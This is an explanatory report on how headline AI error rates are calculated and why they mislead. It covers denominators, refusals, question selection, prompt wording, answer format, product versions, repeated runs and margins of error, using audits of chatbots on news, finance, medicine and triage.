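# How single-number error rates for AI models are produced, reported and misread

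## What an AI error rate is and who publishes one

An AI error rate is the number of answers that a tester judged wrong, divided by a denominator such as all the questions asked, all the answers attempted, or all the factual claims in those answers. Testers calculate these rates for language models, the programs that generate text, and for the chatbots that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The public mostly sees them as single percentages in headlines. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, announced a figure of 45% for answers about the news in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Almost a year later, *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), in the trade publication Professional Adviser, reported on research by the financial technology firm Saturn.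 Eleven days after that, Cawley (2026) reported on a test by the startup Product.ai in *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time*, published on the technology site Tech.co.

These figures measure different things. The EBU's 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant issue, such as a missing source or a false statement. Saturn's 57% is the share of answers that omitted or got wrong at least one element Saturn required, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). The 86% is the share of questions that produced a repeatable contradiction on some checkable detail, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). The three figures therefore don't show that chatbots are worse at shopping than at news.

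### What a test consists of

In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT, on behalf of the British consumer group Which?, how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave confident investment advice.

Whether that answer counts as wrong depends on the tester's answer key and rubric. The answer key lists the answers the tester treats as correct, and here it would give £20,000. The key alone is not enough, because the advice on where to put the money might still be sound. The tester therefore also needs a rubric, the written rules for marking a response. Under a strict rubric, this response would fail for missing the slip. Under a lenient one it might pass, and under one with a middle grade it might count as partly right.

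A grader then applies the rubric to every response. Journalists graded more than 3,000 responses for the EBU. Other testers use an AI grader, a second language model that marks the first one's answers. This is much cheaper, but the AI grader makes mistakes of its own. Finally, the tester counts the marks and divides by a total. Two testers who agree on every mark can still publish different rates if they divide by different totals.

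Graders may mark answers on more than accuracy. Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote benchmark answers to 22 questions and marked several chatbots' repeated responses by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* lists the five criteria they used: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Under a scheme like this, an answer can be entirely true and still lose marks for citing no source.

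In this report, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, used to compare models. An audit is a test of products on questions chosen by an outside body, such as a broadcaster or a consumer group.

### Four measures from one set of marks

Suppose the grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or refused. A refusal is any response that gives no answer, including "I don't know"; some papers call it an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the same three categories for questions with a single right answer. Let c be the number of correct responses, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of refusals.

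Now invent a chatbot that faces 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 25.

| Measure | Formula | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c/(c+i+a) | 60/100 = 60% |
| Share wrong of all questions | i/(c+i+a) | 15/100 = 15% |
| Share wrong of attempted answers | i/(c+i) | 15/75 = 20% |
| Share wrong of non-correct responses | i/(i+a) | 15/40 = 37.5% |

A headline writer could also say the model "fails 40% of the time", since 40 of the 100 questions ended without a right answer. The four failure figures range from 15% to 40%, and all are arithmetically correct.

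The 15% is useful to someone who wants to know how often a question to this chatbot will get a false answer, and the 20% to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have, since refusals are then irrelevant. The 37.5% is harder to interpret. It is the share of the chatbot's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, so it measures how the chatbot fails more than how reliable it is. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no refusals scores 100%, the worst possible result, while a model with 10 right answers, 45 wrong answers and 45 refusals scores 50%.

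Refusals account for the gaps between the 15%, the 20% and the 40%. If a is zero, the second and third measures are equal, and both are simply 100% minus the accuracy. The fourth measure still stands apart, because without refusals it is 100% as soon as the model gives a single wrong answer. (Where the rubric allows partly right answers, their number joins the denominator of every measure that takes in all questions or all non-correct responses, and the tester has to say whether they count as attempts.)

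The measures can also rank tools differently in real tests. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search tools in early 2025. Paid versions gave more right answers than their free equivalents and also more wrong ones, because they declined fewer questions. A buyer would therefore have picked the paid version based on accuracy, but the free one based on the share of all questions answered wrongly.

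The term "hallucination" adds to the confusion. It generally means a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, which is 15% in the invented case. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, which is 37.5%. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a hallucination rate.

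### Why one number

Single-number error rates are older than chatbots. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA began funding shared test sets for speech recognition, so that rival groups could compare scores on the same recordings. The standard score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a program got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. In the ImageNet competition for image recognition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The top-5 error was the share of photographs whose correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 a program called AlexNet brought this down to about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field switched to its methods. A single number worked well for ImageNet because each photograph had a label, programs could not decline to answer, and everybody divided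 by the same total. None of these conditions holds for a chatbot in ordinary use, but companies still report single scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt notes that technology chief executives now recite their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

### Who publishes error rates, and what they want

AI laboratories test their own models, and they would like their newest model to look better than the last. OpenAI's post on hallucination compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini scored slightly lower on accuracy, the usual measure, with 22% against 24% for the older o4-mini. But it answered only 26% of all questions wrongly, against 75% for o4-mini, because it refused to answer about half of them. OpenAI argues that scoreboards should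 penalize confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. This seems right for most uses, but it also favors OpenAI's own newer model, which refuses more.

Leaderboard companies run the same benchmarks on everybody's models and need scores that separate close competitors. As of November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark with 69.47%, ahead of models with 68.56% and 67.85%. A benchmark that every model passes cannot rank them, so when Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge benchmark in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores, which weigh right answers against wrong ones, then fell although the models had not changed. The order of models on a leaderboard may therefore be informative even where the level of the scores mostly reflects how hard the company made the test. The order also depends on the measure,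 because Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, an accuracy rate and a hallucination rate, and a different model led each of them that autumn.

Academics want a finding that a journal will publish, and often a change in policy as well. In February 2025 a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five medical categories, for a total of 250 answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The team rated half of the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, and the headline figure combines the two grades. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports this result and calls for public education and oversight. Journal publication is also slow, so the figure that came out in 2026 described products from early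 2025.

Broadcasters have a more direct stake, since chatbots summarize their journalism and, for some users, replace visits to their sites. When the EBU published its 45% figure, it also announced that its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. Full Fact wants independent scrutiny of AI companies, which in its view should not be "marking their own homework". Its introduction gives no overall percentage and calls the picture "mixed", which is less quotable but probably more accurate. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, publishes a rate at which chatbots repeat false claims. Euronews (2025) reported that NewsGuard's figure for the French company Mistral was 37%. It also cited a separate test, reported by the newspaper Les Echos, on false claims about France and the Macrons, which found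 rates of 58% in English and 31% in French.

Consumer groups write for people who are about to use the product. In September 2025 Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. It published the results with advice to define the question clearly, check the sources, and see a professional before any major financial decision. For these readers, a memorable failure like the Isa answer may be more useful than a precise error rate.

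Some firms that publish error rates also sell a remedy. Saturn, whose *Artificial Authority* (2026) is the source of the 57%, sells AI software to financial advice firms, more than 750 of them by Randall's count. Product.ai, the source of the 86%, checks product claims against evidence. Searchable is an "AI visibility platform", a service for businesses that care how chatbots describe them. Its test of chatbots on British shops produced very different figures for a publisher to choose from. Retail Focus' *Nearly two-thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot inaccuracies* takes its headline from a figure of 64%. Engage Web's *Research finds AI chatbots providing incorrect info on UK retailers* makes clear that this is the share of businesses about which a chatbot made at least one incorrect statement. The share of inaccurate answers was 4% for ChatGPT, 5% for Gemini and 10%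 for Perplexity. A firm that sells help with the problem has an obvious reason to lead with the 64%. The figures are consistent, because if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, twenty answers about one shop have a 64% chance of including at least one error.

Forum AI, another company that tests chatbots, had a similar choice of error rates for its questions about elections. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error.

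Most of the publishers outside the laboratories have some reason to prefer a high error rate, and the laboratories have a reason to prefer a low one for their latest model. That doesn't make their figures false. Saturn may mark fairly, and the EBU's journalists are well placed to recognize a bad source. But a reader can't tell from the percentage alone how much those preferences shaped the test.

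A tester makes several choices that affect an AI model's error rate, roughly in the following order. The tester first picks the questions, and harder ones raise the rate. Next, the tester chooses which product to test, free or paid, with or without web search, and how many times to run each question. The number of questions and the number of runs affect the margin of error, which is the range around the measured rate that chance could explain. The tester then decides how to count refusals, how strict to make the rubric, and whether to count claims, answers or whole questions. Once the figure is published, journalists condense the result, other writers repeat it, and readers judge it with or without a baseline, which is the error rate of a search engine or a person on the same task.

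## Choosing the questions

A hypothetical model gets 5% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones. On a test with 90% easy questions and 10% hard ones, its error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. If the tester reverses the mix, the rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 50% = 45.5%. If the developer then halves both kinds of error, to 2.5% and 25%, the improved model still gets 22.75% wrong on the harder test, more than double the old model's rate on the easier test. A reader who compared those two figures would conclude that the model had got worse.

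Testers choose a mix of questions in roughly four ways. They can sample questions people have really asked, and only this gives a direct estimate of how often those people get wrong answers. Experts can pick questions they believe are common, which works about as well as the experts guess. A benchmark designer can keep the questions that existing models fail, which helps separate strong models from weak ones but raises every model's error rate by an amount nobody can work out from the result. Or a tester can write questions to draw out falsehoods, which may reveal a weakness but not how often it matters in ordinary use.

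### Questions people ask

AI companies hold the records of what people ask their chatbots, so outside testers usually need another source of questions. Aung, Htaik and colleagues tested three chatbots on 195 anonymized questions from callers to the Melbourne Sexual Health Centre's phone line. These are real questions, though from people who chose to phone a clinic. The team also included only questions that experienced nurses could answer correctly. That suits a comparison with nurses, but it may leave out the questions that chatbots would have answered worst.

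Even a perfect sample of real questions gives only an average error rate over everything people ask. If most questions are simple, the overall rate can be low even when the rate is high on the few questions where an error does harm. A tester who cares about those few has a good reason to pick questions by hand.

Which? picked 40 consumer questions by hand, including "Do I need travel insurance?", and used them to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above some search results. Experts, some of them from Which?'s money and legal helplines, marked the 228 responses for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports overall scores out of 100, ranging from 55 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64.

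These scores are not error rates, since an accurate answer could lose marks for failing to recommend a professional.

Which? calls the questions common but gives no figures on how often people ask them, so that description relies on its staff's judgment. Their judgment is probably decent, since the organization runs helplines. But Laughlin explains that the researchers deliberately included one question with a mistake or garbled wording in each of the four subject areas. The Isa question was one of these. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

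Four traps in 40 questions can't explain most of the lost marks. Even if ChatGPT had scored zero on all four, its average on the other 36 would have been about 71, assuming every question counted equally. The Isa trap is fair because a saver could easily misremember the allowance, but the audit doesn't show how often savers do.

Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? adjusted the score in proportion and regards the result, 70 against Gemini's 69, as comparable with the others. It is comparable only if the 12 missing questions were about as hard as the other 28. If Google tends not to show Overviews where they would be poor, the 28 questions were an easier test.

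### Questions that models have failed

OpenAI built its SimpleQA benchmark in 2024 to be hard, by a process that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, set out in detail. Human annotators wrote questions with a single short answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The annotator then looked at responses from four OpenAI models. Unless at least one of the four was incorrect, the annotator had to drop the question and write another. A second annotator answered each surviving question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers matched. The finished set has 4,326 questions. (It still had faults, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later made a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions.)

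A question could pass this filter even if three of the four models answered it correctly, so the filter is looser than "questions that AI gets wrong" suggests. For most of the process, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to include slightly easier questions.

A loose filter can still change the result a lot. Suppose that the four responces come from the invented model above and that its errors are independent of each other. An easy question then has a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of passing the filter, and a hard one has a 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% chance. The filter turns a pool with 10% hard questions into a test with 36%. With fresh responses, the model's error rate rises from 9.5% on the pool to about 21% on the test. The true effect on SimpleQA is unknown, and its annotators presumably wrote obscure questions from the start because they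 needed questions that a model would get wrong.

The filter also favors questions that lead models to guess. OpenAI's rule excluded any question that all four models declined to answer, because a refusal does not count as an incorrect response.

On the finished set, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. OpenAI's best model at the time, o1-preview, got 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong. Wei and colleagues worried that their test was hard only for OpenAI's models, so they also checked Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, and they concluded that the questions were probably challenging for leading models in general. That seems correct, but a test can be hard for every model and still not resemble the questions people ask. Wei and colleagues also note that SimpleQA covers only short questions with one verifiable answer, and they leave open whether a model that does well on these also gets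 its facts right in a long response.

The Decoder (2024), an AI news site, reported the scores on October 30, 2024, and two days later corrected the article to explain that the percentages reflected performance on particularly difficult questions. The journalist had missed how OpenAI selected them. The site also notes that SimpleQA measures what a model learned in training, without internet access. This matters when someone reuses the questions on a product with web search, as testers later did with Google's AI Overviews, because a question that is hard to answer from memory may be easy to look up. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

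Benchmarks like this get easier as models improve, and their owners then have to replace or remove questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the knowledge benchmark of the leaderboard company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. The main result is a net score, 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions. At launch only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues sorted the models into more and less reliable groups but warned against assuming the grouping holds for questions of a different difficulty.

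Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models had mastered for version 1.1 in October 2026, and net scores fell. Removing such questions doesn't have to change every measure, though. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and refuses 100. If the tester removes 300 of the questions it got right, wrong answers still make up 200 of the 300 questions it didn't answer correctly, so that rate stays at two-thirds.

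| Measure | 1,000 questions | 700 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 57% |
| Net score | 50 | 29 |
| Share wrong of all questions | 20% | 29% |
| Share wrong of attempted answers | 22% | 33% |
| Share wrong of non-correct responses | 67% | 67% |

The last measure, Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, stays the same because it leaves out correct answers. A publisher who quoted the share of all questions answered wrong would report a rise of almost half, even though the model had not changed.

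Scores from different versions can sometimes still be compared. That autumn the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a net score of 54 on version 1.1, while the top score on the original version in 2025 was 4.8. Since the new questions were harder, the real improvement was probably larger than the difference in scores.

### Questions written to mislead

The finding that chatbots answer half of all medical questions badly comes from an audit in the journal BMJ Open, led by Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California. The audit covered 250 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all fields where misinformation is common. Tiller and colleagues call their approach "adversarial-like", with prompts "designed to strain models toward misinformation or contraindicated advice", meaning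 advice unsafe for the patient. Two experts per field judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) gives two of the prompts, which differ in how leading they are. "Does 5G cause cancer?" is neutral and has a short answer. "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" assumes the benefits exist, so a chatbot has to reject the premise to answer well. NewsGuard also words some of its prompts to invite a false claim. In the Which? audit, by comparison, one question in ten was a deliberate trap.

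The form of the prompt mattered too. Closed prompts, which called for one of a few set answers, drew highly problematic responses 7% of the time, compared with 32% for open-ended prompts, according to Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science at Tübingen, on ScienceAlert. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports 40 highly problematic responses and 51 non-problematic ones to open-ended prompts.

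These numbers are consistent only if each type had 125 responses, so the experts found a problem in 74 of 125 open-ended responses (59%) and 50 of 125 closed ones (40%). The headline figure would have been 57% with nine open-ended prompts for every closed one, and 42% with the opposite mix.

The researchers concede that real queries are not always adversarial and that their method may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Eickhoff agrees that neutral wording would probably give lower rates, but argues that the conditions reflect how people use chatbots, because most people use the free versions and few word their health questions carefully. His point about free versions is good, but the one about wording is weaker, since a careless question is different from one a researcher designed to mislead. The audit didn't measure how many people ask questions like how much raw milk to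 drink, though some surely do.

Tests on patients' own questions give some idea of the difference. Draelos and colleagues put patients' requests for medical advice to four chatbots, and *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarizes their results. Problematic responses ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and unsafe ones from 5% to 13%. All of these rates were lower than the matching BMJ Open figures, as expected. But the models and the grading also differed, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the whole difference.

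In the BMJ Open audit, researchers pushed five free chatbots towards bad advice, in fields full of misinformation, and got it about half the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer says, less accurately, that the audit was designed as a real-world test, although its article mentions the adversarial framework further down.

### The form of the answer and the person asking

When setting a task, the tester decides how to word the question, how much information to supply, what form the answer must take, and whether a person intervenes between the model's output and the result.

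The amount of information in the questions can by itself greatly change a model's error rate. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models 29 cases based on a medical reference book. When the models had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, they failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time, Eickhoff reports. With examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90%. A headline could therefore call the same models dangerous or brilliant on the same cases, depending on which result it used.

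The answer format was at issue in a dispute over ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how it sorted patients by urgency, known as triage. They wrote 60 case descriptions and ran each in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, any barriers to care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it picked C where the physicians' answer was D.

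All 64 responses concern either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The error rate was 88% for asthma, which accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and 16% for ketoacidosis. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection) and reported them separately. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses to these were correct. Pooling the six conditions gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%.

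The 17% is no more accurate than the 52%, because neither set of conditions reflects how often patients have each one. But someone who saw only the 52% would not guess that the tool recognized every stroke. Ramaswamy qualifies the figure in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, saying that the tool did well on textbook emergencies and struggled in more nuanced cases.

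Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object to the format. The prompt told the tool to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions, conditions they compare to an exam. They began by testing five other models on 17 scenarios of their own. In an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

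The result partly reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues later ran the 60 original cases on six models, so the evidence that the forced letter had caused the errors was weaker than it had first looked.

| Wording and answer format | Acceptable urgency, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, prose | 78.7% | 50% |
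| Patient-style message, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Prose answers now did worst, and did especially badly on emergencies. Part of the reason is the scoring. Every prose answer that counted as too low had recommended same-day care, which the AI graders filed under C because it fell short of D. Also, 60% of the prose answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient should check or report. A chatbot could follow this up in ordinary use, but not in a test with a single message.

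Ramaswamy and colleagues had already accepted in their paper that a single letter doesn't capture hedged advice with several contingencies. They also argued that their written cases made the test lenient, because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients also misreport symptoms, but that a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, which the prompt had banned.

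The 52% did not carry over to other models, so quoting it as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies would be a mistake. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region, and their second study weakens the simple claim that free conversation fixes the problem. Asthma also remains a worry, because the patient in the original case had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and an appointment later that day might be too late.

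Later tests with other cases produced much lower figures. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%). Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The drop from 52% to 8% may partly reflect real progress, but the product, the cases and the scoring all changed.

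The largest gap appears when a person uses the chatbot. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomized study, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with or without a chatbot's help. The chatbots alone identified the right condition almost 95% of the time, an error rate of about 5%. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, an error rate of more than 65%, and did no better than people without a chatbot.

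Users may also contribute to the second figure by leaving out a symptom or ignoring a correct suggestion. It is still the more relevant figure for a health service considering sending patients to a chatbot. The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, likewise regards performance in real triage as the litmus test for diagnostic tools aimed at patients. Such tests require volunteers, which makes them much slower and more expensive than benchmarks.

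## Choosing the product, the number of runs and the margin of error

The name "ChatGPT" doesn't identify exactly what a tester tested. It covers a free tier, several paid tiers and a series of models that OpenAI regularly replaces. Users can often switch web search on or off and choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Instead of using the app, programmers can also send questions to a model from their own software through an application programming interface (API).

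Some testers also pool several brands. The British think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbots' responses about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, an AI companion app. Their reliability varied significantly, so 34.1% may not be close to any one chatbot's error rate.

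### Versions and settings

A trial by Full Fact suggests how much the version can matter. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, such as calling an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window real. Of these, 33 date from before Full Fact published its own article on the claim. At least one version of Gemini was wrong in 21 of those 33 cases, but all three were wrong in only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A tester with access to just one version would have found between a third and about half of the cases in which "Gemini" was wrong. (None of these counts is an error rate, because Full Fact gave no total for the claims it tested.)

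Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, which is not how most people use their products. Google added that the models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The two Gemini 2.5 versions were out of date, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors too. The retest is weak evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company. By then some of the fact checks were online, and Full Fact had already seen chatbots correct their answers by citing them. OpenAI also made a stronger objection, that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. A model that can't open a link has to guess or reply that it can't see the content.

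Full Fact said it made this choice because outsiders can't tell which version of a model an app is using. With an API, a tester can usually name the exact model and control its settings, which makes the test easier to repeat. An app is closer to what the public uses, but the company may add hidden instructions, draw on the user's earlier chats, or change the model without notice.

For someone else to repeat a test, the tester needs to record at least the following.

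| Setting | What it can change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Which models and features the user gets | Free, or the name of the paid plan |
| Model version | Which questions the model gets wrong | The exact version, or the label the app displays |
| Web search | Whether the model recalls a fact or looks it up | On, off or automatic, and whether it searched |
| Reasoning effort | Accuracy on questions with several steps | The level chosen |
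| App or API | Hidden instructions and memory of earlier chats | Which one, and whether memory was on |
| Prompt and temperature | How readily the model guesses, and how much its answers vary | The full wording and the temperature |
| Date and place | Current facts, local rules and the pages a search finds | Date, country and language of every run |

A tester who switches off web search is likely to report a higher error rate than users of the ordinary product would see. Search tools help models answer accurately, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Google's FACTS benchmark therefore has separate parts for questions a model must answer from memory and questions it may look up.

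The prompt can affect the results even when the questions stay the same. The research institute Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified, the benchmark by Haas and colleagues, with an instruction saying that it is "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Models should therefore refuse less often, and so give more right answers and more wrong ones, than they would with a prompt that invites them to admit uncertainty.

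Unreported settings can also leave a large gap between two scores for the same model unexplained. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% accuracy for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify which ones, because publishers of benchmark results often don't report their prompt or temperature.

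Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model picks the most likely word each time, so its answers vary much less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get a more stable result, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, with a chance of being right that ranges evenly from one-third on the hardest question to certainty on the easiest. At normal temperature it gets 33% wrong on average. At zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above one-half, and its error rate falls to 25%, but the rate would still be 33% for people who use the model at normal temperature.

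### Full Fact's daily questions

Most auditors ask each question once or a few times. For its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, the charity Full Fact instead asks leading models the same questions every day. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it promises a public, auditable test with results published in full. It plans a series of reports over a year.

The first report, from autumn 2026, covers ten weeks of daily questions. The 22 that staff marked by hand ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and Full Fact published its benchmark answers in an appendix. The five criteria were:

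- factuality, which covers whether claims are verifiable and represent the evidence correctly;
- transparency, which covers sources, uncertainty and the line between fact and opinion;
- timeliness, or whether the information is current and the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be stale;
- consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and when the user words the question differently;
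- civic responsibility, which covers balance on democratically important questions and not amplifying misinformation.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. Their most serious weakness was probably that they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, which matters to people checking what they are entitled to. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. The chatbots were inconsistent in attributing claims to sources. The trade site Disrupts covered the report under a less balanced headline, *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

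In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. But in such cases, as the title suggests, a tester who asked the question only once would record an error or a correct answer depending on the day, and would not know that the answer was unstable.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers the same 22 questions every day. It always gets 12 right, always gets 4 wrong, and has a 50% chance each day of getting each of the other 6 right. Its average error rate is 7/22, or 32%. A test on a single day would usually give between 27% and 36%, but could give anything from 18% to 45%. It also couldn't distinguish the questions the chatbot always gets wrong from those it might get right if asked again. Ten weeks of daily runs would show both the average and the six unstable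 questions.

Answers can also change because the company updated the model, new pages appeared online, or the correct answer itself changed. In Full Fact's earlier trial, Grok at first attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its fact check, Grok corrected that error but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. Two responses are too few to tell whether the fact check caused the improvement or Grok would have answered differently anyway. A daily record helps, because chance should make answers flip back and forth, while an update should produce a more lasting change.

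Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. A chatbot might give the same outdated benefit rate every day for ten weeks.

### Calculating the margin of error

Even if a chatbot always gave the same answers, its error rate would depend partly on which questions happened to be in the test. The margin of error estimates the size of this effect. For n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, with a measured error rate of p, the usual formula is:

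margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error on either side of the measured rate for a 95% range. If a tester drew many sets of questions from the same pool and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The formula gives the same margin for accuracy as for the error rate, because p and 1 − p swap places.

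| Result | Calculation | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% correct on 4,326 questions | 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09/4,326) | ±0.9 points | 90.1% to 91.9% |
| 20% wrong on 40 questions | 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/40) | ±12 points | 8% to 32% |
| 35% wrong on 30 prompts | 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/30) | ±17 points | 18% to 52% |

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions and the Which? audit had 40. Because n is under a square root in the formula, halving the margin takes four times as many questions, which is expensive if an expert has to write and mark each one. A rate of exactly 35% on 30 prompts would have to be an average over several chatbots or runs, since 35% of 30 is 10.5. The formula then tends to give a range that is somewhat too wide.

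Detecting a difference between two models also takes many questions. Miller calculates that a tester needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The calculation rests on fairly favorable assumptions, including that both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

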